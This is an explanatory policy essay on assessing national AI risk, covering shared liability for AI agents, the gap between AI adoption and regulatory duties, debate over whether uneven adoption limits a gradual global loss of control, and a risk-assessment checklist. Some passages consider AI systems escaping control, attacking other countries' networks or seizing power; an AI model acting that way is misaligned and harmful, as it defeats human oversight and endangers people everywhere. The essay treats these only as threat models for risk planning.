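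Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment companies to reimburse most people who were tricked into sending an instant payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's company and the recipient's company each pay half. Customers who were grossly negligent can lose this protection, unless they were vulnerable.

Reimbursement by itself only moves the loss from the victim to the companies. But a bank that opens an account for a fraudster now pays half of what the fraudster steals, so it has a reason to check new customers more carefully. The rule could also make some customers careless, which is why the exception for gross negligence matters. A government could apply the same idea to AI by making the company that supplies an AI agent share the cost of the agent's mistakes with the organisation that uses it. This would work best if both could help prevent those mistakes.

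### When use arrives and when duties apply

Companies that build or use AI already have to obey general laws, such as those on fraud, negligence and data protection. Duties specific to AI often start after AI is already widely used. The table compares Microsoft's estimates of AI use in the second quarter of 2026 with the dates of some of the main duties.

| Place | AI user share | When AI-specific duties apply |
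|---|---|---|
| UAE | 73.3% | No general AI law, mostly voluntary guidance |
| Singapore | 64.3% | No general AI law, mostly voluntary guidance |
| France | 49.6% | EU duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| South Korea | 40.6% | AI Basic Act since January 2026, with at least a year's grace period for fines |
| United States | 33.0% | State laws for large developers: California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |

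The EU's high-risk category includes AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. Duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Other parts of the law already apply, including bans on certain uses and duties for companies that develop general-purpose models.

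A postponement matters more when use is growing quickly. Suppose employers were using AI to screen 1 million job applications a year when the duties were due to start, and that this rate doubled every year. Over a 16-month delay, they would screen about 2.2 million applications, compared with 1.3 million if the rate had stayed the same. Whether the delay increases harm also depends on whether the duties would have worked. The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, so starting on time might have increased paperwork more than it protected people.

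The American laws cover a different part of the risk, the safety of the models themselves. California requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will also require large developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If these rules make the models safer, countries that import them benefit too, but the rules don't require organisations in those countries, such as a Kenyan benefits office, to check the decisions they make with AI.

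Voluntary measures fill some of the gap. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but note that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary. A company can weaken a voluntary commitment when a competitor gets ahead, so these commitments should count for less in a risk assessment than duties a regulator enforces.

### Does uneven adoption make a worldwide catastrophe less likely?

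Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI, could become global and permanent. Jedlička finds this unlikely because the United States, the EU and China have very different laws and institutions, which shape what companies gain from using AI and what the public will accept. For example, the EU's job protections and social security may help it absorb job losses, while China's Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. Some societies would therefore probably keep control even if others lost it.

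How much this lowers the risk depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five regions has a 30% chance of losing control. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five regions lose control is about 0.2%. Now add a 10% chance of a common cause that makes every region lose control, such as a flaw in models they all use. The chance of a worldwide loss of control rises to about 10%, nearly all of it from the common cause. Different speeds of adoption help only as far as they make a common cause less likely or less harmful.

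One reply to Jedlička is that slow countries may copy the leaders quickly. A government that sees a rival's army or tax office improve with AI has a reason to adopt it too, before anyone knows whether it is safe. Kulveit and colleagues stress this kind of competition. History only partly supports the reply, because access to new technologies has spread ever faster but countries have continued to differ widely in how intensively they use them. Gradual loss of control would require deep dependence on AI, not just access. But if AI agents become able to take over existing work without much reorganisation, the gaps in use could close much faster than they did for earlier technologies.

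Another reply is that a country can suffer from AI that it has not adopted. If an AI system escaped control in one country, it could attack computer networks in others or disrupt world markets. In scenarios where AI seizes power suddenly, the danger depends on how capable the most advanced systems are, so low use among officials in Nairobi would offer little protection. Uneven progress can also be dangerous, because a country far behind in an arms race may take greater risks to catch up. Jedlička considers such a race between the United States and China more realistic than a uniform spread of AI.

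Jedlička's argument is therefore a good reason to assign a lower probability to a slow loss of control that follows the same path everywhere. But it is only weak evidence that a country is safe from a sudden catastrophe, so low adoption does not justify leaving that risk out of a national assessment.

### A checklist for a national risk assessment

1. List specific harms, such as wrongly refused benefits or attacks on hospitals. For each one, note whether it grows with the country's own use, with AI capability elsewhere or with delay in defence.
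2. For harms that grow with use, forecast the number of uses and not just the number of users. The low, central and high adoption forecasts should each have their own estimate of harm.
3. For harms from outside, use evidence on what the most capable AI can do and on who is attacking. Do not lower the estimate because few people in the country use AI.
4. Compare when attackers and defenders are likely to have each capability. Look separately at small hospitals, local governments and other organisations that adopt late, and ask whether a central body could supply them with defences.
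5. Estimate the chance of harm per use from cases in which someone checked the outcome. Complaints alone will miss many victims, and their number can rise simply because complaining becomes easier.
6. Estimate what share of harm the present safeguards prevent, and test them again after criminals have had time to adapt. Count compensation separately, because a victim who gets money back has still been defrauded.
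7. Trace every essential service to the AI models, data centres and technical suppliers behind it. Find out how many services would stop if one of them failed, and how long each could continue without it.
8. Compare the date when each use becomes common with the date when a duty starts to apply and a regulator can enforce it. For the time in between, identify the general laws that already cover the harm.
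9. Subtract the harm that the old way of working would have caused. If AI wrongly refuses 2% of claims and caseworkers wrongly refused 3%, replacing the caseworkers reduces the number of mistakes, even though the AI's own mistakes are new.
10. Treat rare catastrophes separately from average harm. Ask which causes could affect many countries at once, and whether the country could still run its essential services if they did.
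11. Set thresholds for action in advance. For example, a government could require an independent audit once AI handles a tenth of benefit claims, so that the safeguard arrives before most of the use.
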